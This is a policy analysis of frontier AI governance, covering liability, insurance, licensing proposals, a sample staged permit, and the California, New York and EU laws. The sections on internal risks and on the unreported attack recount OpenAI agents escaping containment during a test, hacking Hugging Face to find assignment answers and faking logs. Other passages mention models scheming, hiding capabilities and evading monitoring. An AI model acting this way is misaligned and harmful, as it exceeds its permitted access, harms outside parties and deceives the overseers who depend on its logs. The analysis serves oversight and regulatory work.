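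Strict liability still fails for the worst outcomes. If an AI system killed millions of people, no company could pay the damages, and there might be no court left to order payment. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes collecting for these catastrophes in advance, by adding punitive damages when a company causes a smaller accident that it can pay for.

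A simplified calculation shows how large the damages would be. Let P be the chance that a system causes a catastrophe and H the harm it would do. Let p be the chance that the same danger first appears in a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit. The company faces the full expected harm if the punitive damages in that lawsuit are

D = P × H / p.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, the catastrophe would cause $10 trillion in harm, and the chance of the smaller accident is one in 1,000. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $10 million, so D, the damages the company pays after the smaller accident, is $10 billion. The company has a one in 1,000 chance of paying that amount, so it has reason to spend up to $10 million to remove the danger.

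The damages depend heavily on P, the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. If the court put P at one in 100,000, the damages would be $100 billion. A jury would have to choose an estimate after hearing experts who disagree by factors of ten or more.

The AI LEAD Act, a narrower plan that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue a developer in federal court over a defective design or a failure to warn. This would settle whether product law covers software such as chatbots, which courts have been deciding case by case. The bill deals with harm that has already happened and wouldn't cover Weil's uninsurable risks. It lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

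### Proof, money and time

Victims of AI may find it harder than a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi to prove who harmed them. If a criminal planned a fraud with the help of two chatbots and a search engine, the victim would have to show that the fraud would have failed without one particular chatbot, and the conversations are on its developer's servers. Under strict liability, the victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness but would still have to prove causation. Lawyers can demand the records once a case begins, as they did in Benavides, but this helps only if the company has kept them and the victim knows whom to sue. Causation is easier to prove when an AI agent does the damage itself, such as by breaking into a computer, because its actions usually leave a log.

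The judgment-proof problem is harder to solve. A company with $5 billion in assets would treat Weil's $10 billion award as a $5 billion one and spend half as much on prevention as it should. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* notes that the required cover would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Several states, including Florida, don't let a company insure against punitive damages for its own misconduct, so a law requiring this insurance would have to override those rules.

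Slow courts weaken liability in two ways. First, damages due years from now matter less to a company. If its money earns 10% a year, a $243 million award due in six years and three months costs it only about $134 million today, leaving aside any interest the court adds. Second, an AI developer might release several generations of models before a jury rules on the first. Defenders of liability reply that a developer should become more careful long before any verdict, because it acts on what it expects a court to do. Insurance also helps, since the company has to pay the premium every year.

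Companies might also learn to prevent only the small accidents that lead to lawsuits. Weil concedes that liability could strongly encourage them to eliminate these warning shots "without doing very much to mitigate the catastrophic risk". He would therefore allow the extra damages only if the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. If a model helped a hacker rob a bank, for example, better controls on hacking might prevent much worse attacks, so the extra damages could apply. If a model gave someone the wrong dose of a medicine, the cheapest fix would probably be better medical data, so the extra damages would not apply. The test makes sense, but the court would have to decide another hypothetical question.

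Liability looks like a good supplement for harms that victims can trace and companies can afford to compensate. Weil's proposal to extend it to catastrophes is ingenious, but it relies on juries to estimate probabilities that specialists can't agree on.

### Conditions set by insurers

Insurers can set conditions much as a permit office does. Before covering a robotaxi fleet, an insurer can inspect the company's records and limit its cover to certain districts, hours or numbers of cars. It can charge more after a bad year or make the company pay the first part of every claim. Policies usually run for a year, so both sides regularly reconsider the terms. California's deployment permits never expire, so they have no renewal date that would prompt a similar review.

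Insurance has helped control the risks of new technology before. The Hartford Steam Boiler company began insuring boilers in 1866, when explosions were common, and sent engineers to inspect the ones it covered. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became UL, which tests electrical goods. UL later helped develop UL 4600, a standard for driverless-car safety cases.

An insurer's conditions constrain a company only if it needs outside cover. Texas and California both require insurance but let companies insure themselves, so a rich company may never deal with an outside insurer. An insurer that can lose at most $5 million on a fleet has little reason to study how the software might kill 50 people. Insurers also have little reason to address harms that seldom lead to claims, such as blocked fire engines.

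Frontier AI is especially hard to insure. Insurers have few past losses to base prices on, and a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Some prefer to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover, for use from January 2026. If the law made insurance compulsory and nobody would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban. If only two or three insurers would sell it, they would in effect decide which models the public could use, without the public notice or right of appeal that permit applicants usually get.

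### The four questions

1. **How fast does the regime act on new evidence?** Lawsuits are the slowest method so far. The Benavides case is still open more than seven years after the crash. Arizona's suspension of Uber took only eight days, but that was a governor's order rather than liability at work. Texas can now act without waiting for a court, though not immediately when a car is dangerous.

2. **How finely can it adjust?** A jury can divide blame precisely, as it did between Tesla and McGee, but it awards a sum of money and doesn't tell the company what to change. Insurers can be as precise as a regulator. The Texas department can restrict an authorisation instead of suspending it, though its high threshold means that it may seldom do so.

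3. **Who holds the evidence?** The company does until someone sues. A lawsuit can then bring out more than a regulator's request would, as the recovered Tesla data shows, but a settlement can stop that within days. The Tempe evidence became public because the NTSB investigated.

4. **Does it loosen as well as tighten?** Liability sets no advance limits that anyone would need to loosen, so a careful company can expand as fast as it likes, and so can a careless one. Insurers reward a good record with lower premiums and wider cover, partly because they compete for customers. Texas must lift a suspension or restriction promptly once a company has corrected the problem and certified that it has done so.

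## Proposals to license frontier AI

No American law requires a company to get a licence before it trains or releases a frontier AI model. Since 2023, researchers, members of Congress and the head of one leading developer have proposed rules that would change this, ranging from a compulsory test with no pass mark to a permanent ban.

### The 2023 proposals

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early case in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that ordinary regulation would struggle with frontier models because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and copies can spread quickly.

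"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) proposed official safety standards, a register of frontier developers and a way to enforce the standards. Developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders test it, base the release decision on the results, and keep watching for new dangers afterwards. For enforcement, the paper considered both a supervisor with power to punish breaches and a licence, which might cover training as well as release.

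In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework for an AI law. An independent oversight body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep its licence, a company would have to manage risks, test before release, control its data and report incidents, and the body could audit it. The conditions would last as long as the licence, but the framework did not grant permission in stages.

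### A compulsory test with no pass mark

Two years later the same senators introduced a narrower bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations such as an addition). A hundred thousand chips, each doing a quadrillion useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 12 days.

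The developer would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). It couldn't give anyone outside the company access to the system until it complied. The minimum fine would be $1 million a day.

The department would estimate how likely the system was to escape human control, help an enemy build weapons or cause other listed harms. Its testers would have to attack the system's safeguards as skilfully as real criminals would. The developer would then get a report on the risks. The bill makes release conditional on cooperation but sets no safety standard, so the developer could release the system whatever the report found.

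Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nonetheless calls this a de facto regulatory scheme, because developers must supply information or pay, and predicts that it will grow into active regulation. The senators seem to intend that. The energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of the bill becoming law and update it every year. The plan would include recommendations on certification and licensing based on the test results.

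The bill comes close to what McCray, Oye and Petersen call planned adaptation, since it pairs a promise to reconsider the rules with a programme for gathering facts. But the secretary couldn't update the 10^26 threshold alone. A new definition would take effect only if Congress approved it in a resolution that became law.

The bill went to the Senate commerce committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The idea has some support beyond the bill's sponsors, since a much longer draft bill from Sen. Blackburn's office has sections with the same headings.

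### A ban and a pause

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had written safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements, according to Sanders's office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). MeriTalk reported that the regulator would be a new cabinet-level agency.

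The pause would lead to ex ante licensing, because the new agency would have to set up a process for reviewing models before development resumed. The ban has no such process, so a company could not build a superintelligent system no matter how much safety evidence it had.

Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Today's best models already match skilled people at many tasks, so a court might decide that the ban covers products now on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the sponsors hadn't released the full text and that support for the bill was unclear.

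### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, and his company favoured disclosure rules over binding limits in 2023 and 2024, because nobody knew what form the risks would take and early rules might have missed them. By mid-2026 he thought the risks were clear. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft, with compulsory testing and a government power to block or reverse a release.

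Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June that would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. An outside evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, examine the models and publish its own view.

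Despite the comparison with aircraft, the framework has no equivalent of a type certificate. A developer could release a model once it had published the required documents, and the agency would act only after one of four violations:

- the developer hasn't completed and published its reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator didn't get enough time or access;
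- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from releasing further models until it corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. This is closer to a general permit than to the FAA's approval of a new airliner. Anthropic presents these powers as options and suggests that lawmakers could begin with a lighter version.

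In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers had to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that work on safety could keep up. In November, he turned this argument into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the company, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The plan would let the government block risky training, a power the June framework lacked. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

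The newest idea is a speed limit, which would make a company wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the proposed legal wait as 60 to 90 days and notes that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself.

Even a short wait could matter. To use invented numbers, suppose a company takes six months to build a model, and each new model halves the time needed for the next. The second takes three months, the third six weeks, and the company finishes ten models within a year. If each model had to wait 90 days before work on its successor began, the company would finish two in that year. With a 14-day wait, it would finish three. The effect would be much weaker if most of the work on the next model could continue without AI help.

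A company could avoid the 60- or 90-day wait by releasing a series of small improvements, none of which counted as a much stronger model. Waiting by itself also proves nothing about a model, much as test miles on empty roads prove little about a car. The wait is useful only if somebody tests the model during that time and can extend the wait when the results are bad.

### Licences and stages compared

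| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What the developer must show | After approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Releasing, and perhaps training, a frontier model | A supervisor or licensing body | A risk assessment and outside tests | Continued monitoring |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | Developing an advanced or high-risk model | An independent oversight body | Working programmes for risk, testing, data and incidents | Audits for as long as the licence lasts |
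| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Training with more than 10^26 operations | The Energy Department tests but can't refuse | That it has cooperated | A duty to supply information on request |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Developing advanced AI | A new federal agency | Whatever the agency's rules require | The ban on superintelligence remains |
| Amodei's plan, 2026 | A large developer with powerful models | Evaluators assess, and the government can block | Risk tests and a wait before AI research use | Evaluators inside the company, regular reports and possible restrictions |

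None of these proposals creates a full staged permit system. The 2025 bill sets a single entry requirement, and the review that would follow the Sanders pause looks like a one-time licence, though the agency could add conditions. Both 2023 proposals attach lasting duties to an approval that a company either has or lacks. Amodei's plan comes closest because it treats the use of a model for AI research as a separate step with its own condition, but it doesn't include a process for moving from a small release to a large one.

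### Capture and favouritism

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is that a leading company wants rules its rivals will find harder to meet. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and asked why its chief executive should set the pace.

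Defenders reply that the thresholds exempt small companies. A startup with $20 million in revenue would have no obligations under Anthropic's framework. Lawfare reports that startups dispute how much such exemptions help them. One plausible reason is that many startups build their products on a large developer's model and would suddenly lose their service if the agency restricted that model.

Whether the speed limit favours the leader depends on which model the law uses as the baseline for "much stronger". If the law compares a new model with the company's own last one, every company waits and the leader keeps its lead. If the baseline is the best model anywhere, only the leader waits and its rivals catch up. Sacks's charge is much stronger against the first version.

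Officials may also use a licence to reward friends and punish critics, which was Epstein's complaint about permits in general. But the federal government already holds back some models without a licensing law. Trump's June 2026 order set up reviews that are officially voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that by August the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would give officials less discretion than they have now. Under Anthropic's framework, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for each remedy and to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

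### Measurement and expertise

AI regulators have no measure comparable to the crash counts that driverless-car regulators can use, and most proposals start from computing power because it's easy to count. Caputo (2025) explains that this worked while a larger initial training run predictably produced a more capable model. He argues that this period may be ending, which would undermine rules that rely on that relationship. Developers now get much of their improvement from later training and from letting a model reason for longer before it answers, and a threshold based on one big run can miss both. Anthropic accepts part of this criticism and suggests adding a threshold based on abilities.

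Testing abilities directly is also hard. Suppose testers try 3,000 times to get a model to help with a biological weapon and always fail. By the rule of three, the chance that any one attempt succeeds is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If 50,000 people made a serious attempt after release, as many as 50 could still succeed. The real risk is higher, because attackers can share a working trick online within hours. A model may also behave better when it detects a test. Under the 2025 bill, the department would look for scheming behaviour, which includes hiding "true capabilities and objectives" from people.

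These are good reasons to distrust a single pass mark, but weaker reasons to skip testing, since a test that finds a dangerous ability is informative even though a clean result proves little. They also favour staged permits, which let the regulator see how a model behaves with a few hundred users before millions have it.

The government may not have the staff to judge the results. The 2025 bill would give the Energy Department the job with no new funding, Chemical Facility Security News pointed out, though the department's nuclear weapons laboratories have experience with classified risks. One answer is to license inspectors instead of models. Under a draft published by Rep. Trahan's office, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), government-licensed outside auditors would check whether frontier developers follow the rules and control their risks adequately. Six of the draft's sponsors introduced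 its core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

Private auditors could have the same conflict of interest as Boeing's delegates. Anthropic concedes that a mature group of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet and that developers might shop for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Random assignment would remove most of an evaluator's incentive to please the developer, provided that the developer also has no say over the fee.

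### Open models and foreign rivals

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can run and modify them. The 2025 bill treats this as deployment, so the developer would have to join the testing programme first. Because the bill has no pass mark, it wouldn't stop the release. The bill could still affect people who use the model, because it defines a developer to include anyone who "owns, or substantially modifies" a covered system for commercial use. A ten-person company that adapted a very large open model could face the same minimum fine as the original maker, $365 million a year.

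Supporters of open models argue that published weights let outside researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from controlling the technology. A law could protect most of these benefits by requiring the original developer to do the testing and exempting those who adapt a model without adding dangerous abilities. Some conflict between licensing and open release would remain, because anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, which makes it unsafe to publish a model that depends on them for its safety.

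The remaining objection is that American rules would help China. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's reply that the United States has other ways to slow China and a large enough lead to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei wants to keep export controls on China while seeking a safety agreement with it.

The reply is reasonable for a single delay but weaker for repeated delays. A company that waited 90 days twice a year could lose up to six months of lead each year if AI help accounted for all its progress and foreign rivals didn't slow down. The real loss would be smaller because neither condition would fully hold, but developers do treat such delays as serious. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when Anthropic postponed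 its next model.

### Licensing the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. Rules about uses would reach every hospital, bank and school that adopts AI, while rules about models have to define a model, which is difficult because developers change theirs constantly.

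A company is easier to identify than a model. If yearly spending on AI research triggers the license requirement, a developer can't escape it by splitting one training run into several or by moving effort into later training. Much of the danger also comes from how the company behaves, including how well it guards its weights, who can overrule its safety staff, and what it does with models it never releases. Cruise's silence about its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian in 2023 was a failure of company conduct.

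Regulating AI at the company level has two weaknesses. First, a small company can build something dangerous, especially by adapting a larger developer's published model, and a spending threshold would miss it. Second, if one model proves unsafe, suspending the developer's licence would also take its safe models away from everyone who relies on them.

Transport regulators approve both companies and products. An airline needs its own certificate, and its aircraft need approved designs. Anthropic's framework also mixes the two approaches, since its trigger combines computing power with the developer's revenue or spending. The natural way to divide a staged permit is to have the company prove once that it can keep secrets, monitor its systems and report honestly, and then to set conditions for each model.

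### An illustrative staged permit

The permit below is an illustration and doesn't come from any bill. It covers one model from an imaginary developer that already holds a company licence. All the numbers are invented, and a real regulator would have to justify its own.

| Stage | Condition | Reporting duty | Trigger for restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Stop for tests each time the total computing power used doubles | Results for the four risks within 7 days | A score above the agreed limit stops training until security improves |
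| Internal use | At most 1,000 copies at once, with no open internet access, and a 60-day wait before AI research use | Any attempt to evade monitoring, within 24 hours | One confirmed attempt means that a person must approve each action |
| Limited access | 200 vetted organisations | A weekly count of successful tricks against the safeguards | If a trick still works 72 hours after discovery, the developer switches off the affected ability |
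| General access | Identity checks for advanced biology and hacking functions | Serious harm within 24 hours, other misuse monthly | Evidence of real help in an attack returns that function to vetted users |
| Release of weights | The model passes the danger tests with its safeguards removed | A yearly review of known misuse | Serious misuse bars the developer from publishing the weights of stronger models |

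Suppose tests at the model's second training check show that it can break into a company network without help. Instead of ending the project, the regulator can hold the next block of training until the developer has better protection against theft, because a stolen copy would now be more dangerous. If the model later does well in internal use, the regulator can raise the limit from 1,000 copies to 5,000 before any customer has access to it.

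Three features of the permit respond to failures in the vehicle cases. Incident reports would include the raw logs, so the regulator wouldn't have to rely on the developer's description, as the DMV relied on Cruise's. Every condition would have a review date, perhaps 60 days away, when the regulator would have to loosen it or give reasons for keeping it. The permit would also limit the number of copies running, whereas California's deployment permits don't limit the number of cars.

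The permit also needs a rule for updates, and Anthropic's framework has a usable one. It requires a new public assessment when a model is materially more capable in a dangerous area or has materially weaker safeguards. An update that met either test would return the model to limited access, and the developer could install other updates immediately. But the developer would decide which updates are material, and Boeing's handling of MCAS shows how that can go wrong. Spot checks by evaluators inside the company would help.

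### Where the comparison with vehicles fails

A permit for a self-driving car can be tied to its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to drive. A general AI model has no such natural boundary, because it answers questions about cooking and about viruses through the same text box. The developer can limit who uses the model, which tools it can operate and which subjects it will discuss, but some users will work hard to get round those limits, a problem that weather and road conditions don't pose for cars. The permit's boundaries therefore hold only as well as the developer's safeguards, and a regulator has to keep testing them.

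AI models also differ from driverless cars because they can do damage while still inside the company. A driverless car parked in a garage endangers nobody, so California can reasonably begin its controls at the public road. Axios reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. The 2025 bill's ban on unapproved deployment wouldn't have applied, because it covers only access outside the developer's custody, although the bill's duty to take part in testing might have begun before deployment.

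Published weights can't be recalled. Waymo updated every car in its June 2026 recall within two weeks, but a developer that finds a fault in an open model can't make anyone install a better version, and a criminal would have good reason not to. Publishing the weights, the last stage of the illustrative permit, is therefore the only stage that can't be reversed, so it needs far stronger evidence than the others. Theft has the same effect as publication, so the security conditions have to start during training.

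The most serious difference between self-driving cars and frontier AI is the size of the first bad failure. Staged permits rely on learning from small failures, such as the Cruise crash, which injured one person. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the regulator would learn from it only after perhaps millions of deaths. Amodei concedes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the most powerful systems may come to resemble weaponizable nuclear materials more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules.

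Staged permits can still be useful because large failures often have small precursors. If a model tries to switch off its monitoring during a harmless task, the regulator gets a warning with almost no harm done. But the regulator has to act on such signs before anyone is hurt, and will sometimes restrict a model that would have been harmless. It also has to set each stage so that people could survive the worst failure possible there. If nobody can say how bad that failure might be, the case for prohibition becomes stronger than the case for staged permits. Sanders and Amodei disagree mainly about how close that point is.

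### The four questions

1. **How fast would the regime act on new evidence?** The 2025 bill would produce a test report before release but gives the department no power to act on it. Anthropic would allow 15 days to report a critical incident, which is slow for software that can copy itself or spread a trick in hours. If the agency had to sue for every remedy, a court case would add months, so the framework suggests emergency orders that lapse unless a court upholds them.

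2. **How finely could it adjust?** The Sanders ban couldn't adjust at all without a new law. Anthropic's framework allows fines, a block on future models and limits on existing ones, but restricts the agency to four listed violations. An official who saw a new danger that no evaluator had reported would have to wait.

3. **Who would hold the evidence?** The developer would, and the 2025 bill gives the government the widest access, down to the weights. That creates a second place from which a spy could steal them. Evaluators inside the company see more of its daily work and leave the weights where they are. Anthropic's framework also protects employees who report safety problems, and would bar contracts that silence them.

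4. **Would it loosen as well as tighten?** The testing programme in the 2025 bill would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the Sanders pause would end when the new agency had its rules. Anthropic wants an agency to review every year which developers the rules cover. None of the proposals gives a developer with a good record a right to easier conditions on a particular model.

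## Conditions on frontier AI without a permit

No proposal to license frontier AI has become law. In late 2026, developers work under state and European laws that mostly require disclosure, and under rules they wrote themselves. California can fine large developers that break their own safety frameworks, and New York will soon be able to do the same.

### California's SB 53

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required leading AI companies to hire outside auditors every year and maintain a kill switch, as Mission Local recounts. A year later he signed a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes training done after the first run, which partly addresses the objection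 that computing thresholds miss later improvements. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties.

A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The framework describes how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, which results call for stronger safeguards, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the models its own staff use. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any part outside evaluators played in them.

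The law requires the company to follow its framework, so the framework works rather like a permit that the company wrote for itself. The company can also rewrite it, and for a material change it only has to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Waymo also chooses its own operational design domain, but it needs the DMV's approval to widen it.

Within weeks, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating one of these frameworks, Fortune (2026) reported. The group said OpenAI had released a model that had reached its "high" level of cybersecurity risk without the safeguards against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour that the framework required. OpenAI disputed this. The dispute depends on the wording of a document that OpenAI wrote and can revise.

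A company can also keep some of its promises out of the framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its main safety policy voluntary. California can still sue a large developer for materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

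No official can use SB 53 to delay a release, limit a model's users or order a new safeguard. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) defends this as a first step. It argues that governments face an "evidence dilemma", since early rules may be bad and late rules may come after the harm, and that SB 53 eases it by generating evidence for later laws. This dilemma is Collingridge's problem again. The law also contains a modest form of planned adaptation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The legislature would have to pass another law to change them.

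SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. A large developer must give staff who manage the risk of serious incidents an anonymous way to raise concerns, and must update them monthly on its investigation. A similar law would have given the Cruise employees who learned of the dragging within hours a way to report it.

### New York's registration rule

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. The amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

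The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a developer to report a serious incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened, while California allows 15 days. Both states also require large developers to send officials regular confidential summaries of the risks from their internal models. In California, a large developer can set any reasonable schedule by writing to the state, while in New York the state must agree to the schedule. New York expressly allows officials to share the summaries with other agencies, but California's list of reports that officials may pass on doesn't include them.

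New York also has the closest thing to a permit in American frontier AI law. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it renews every two years or when the information materially changes. The developer also pays a share of the cost of oversight. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts but nothing about safety, so it resembles Texas's authorisation for driverless cars more than California's permits.

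The office that runs the scheme is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which has "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It could therefore add detail to the duties without new legislation, within the limits of the statute. Hochul has suggested that the state might require a kill switch, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The office hired its first full-time employee only in September. On 17 November, when developers could already register, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

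### The EU's power to restrict a model

The law firm Steptoe considers the rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act the closest existing parallel to SB 53. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking its safeguards), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Most of the resulting documents go to the Commission's AI Office, not the public.

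The provider doesn't need approval before release, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself, require the provider to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. California's DMV gained similar powers over driverless cars in 2026, but it also requires a permit first.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main duties apply to | Models above 10^26 operations, from developers with over $500 million in revenue | The same | Models presumed risky above 10^25 operations |
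| Published | Safety framework and a report on each new model | The same | Summary of training data |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay, which the code of practice puts at 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
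| Power to restrict an unsafe model | None | None in the statute | Yes |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe. California's maximum fine for one violation would equal about ten minutes of that revenue.

The European power also has gaps. The Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the market, so it is much less certain than the state laws to cover a model used only inside the company. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months, and a recall would do little about an open model whose weights people have already copied.

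### The attack that no law covered

A short reporting deadline helps only if the event counts as an incident. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a test in the summer of 2026 apparently did not count. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up, and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

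On 10 August a California emergency official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. If nobody has been hurt and no catastrophic harm has occurred, a developer must report only if a model used deception against the developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to draw out that behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

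The attack fits the first two conditions fairly well. Investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception harder to deny. OpenAI's test measured hacking, not deception. But the attack injured nobody and caused limited financial damage, so a developer could argue that it didn't show a higher risk of mass death or a billion-dollar loss.

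Arnold and Llerena object that this reverses the purpose of reporting, since a developer often can't tell how much risk an incident indicates until someone investigates it. They would require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody was harmed. California's vehicle rules likewise don't require a report when a car enters a closed freeway lane without hitting anything.

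The state's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable for a stolen laptop but less convincing for hundreds of agents attacking an outside company, especially since a report takes little effort to file. A report must include the date, a short plain description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A developer may amend its report if it learns more but doesn't have to.

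The public therefore learned most of what it knows from the victim, OpenAI and the investigators OpenAI let in. The investigators examined 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They agreed not to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards and response had been adequate. The state attorney general has since announced an investigation. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

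At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

### Federal attempts to override the states

On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so these laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

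Congress has considered overriding state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft that Roll Call covered in June 2026 would do so for three years. A Senate draft reported in September would also override state laws, but in exchange it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Neither had become law by early December.

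The effect of overriding the state laws depends on what replaces them. A federal agency that could restrict a model would have a power that California and New York lack. An override without such an agency would remove the main binding American rules written for frontier developers and leave the officially voluntary federal reviews in place.

As a less drastic option, both states already let their offices accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is about as strict.

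### Conditions companies set for themselves

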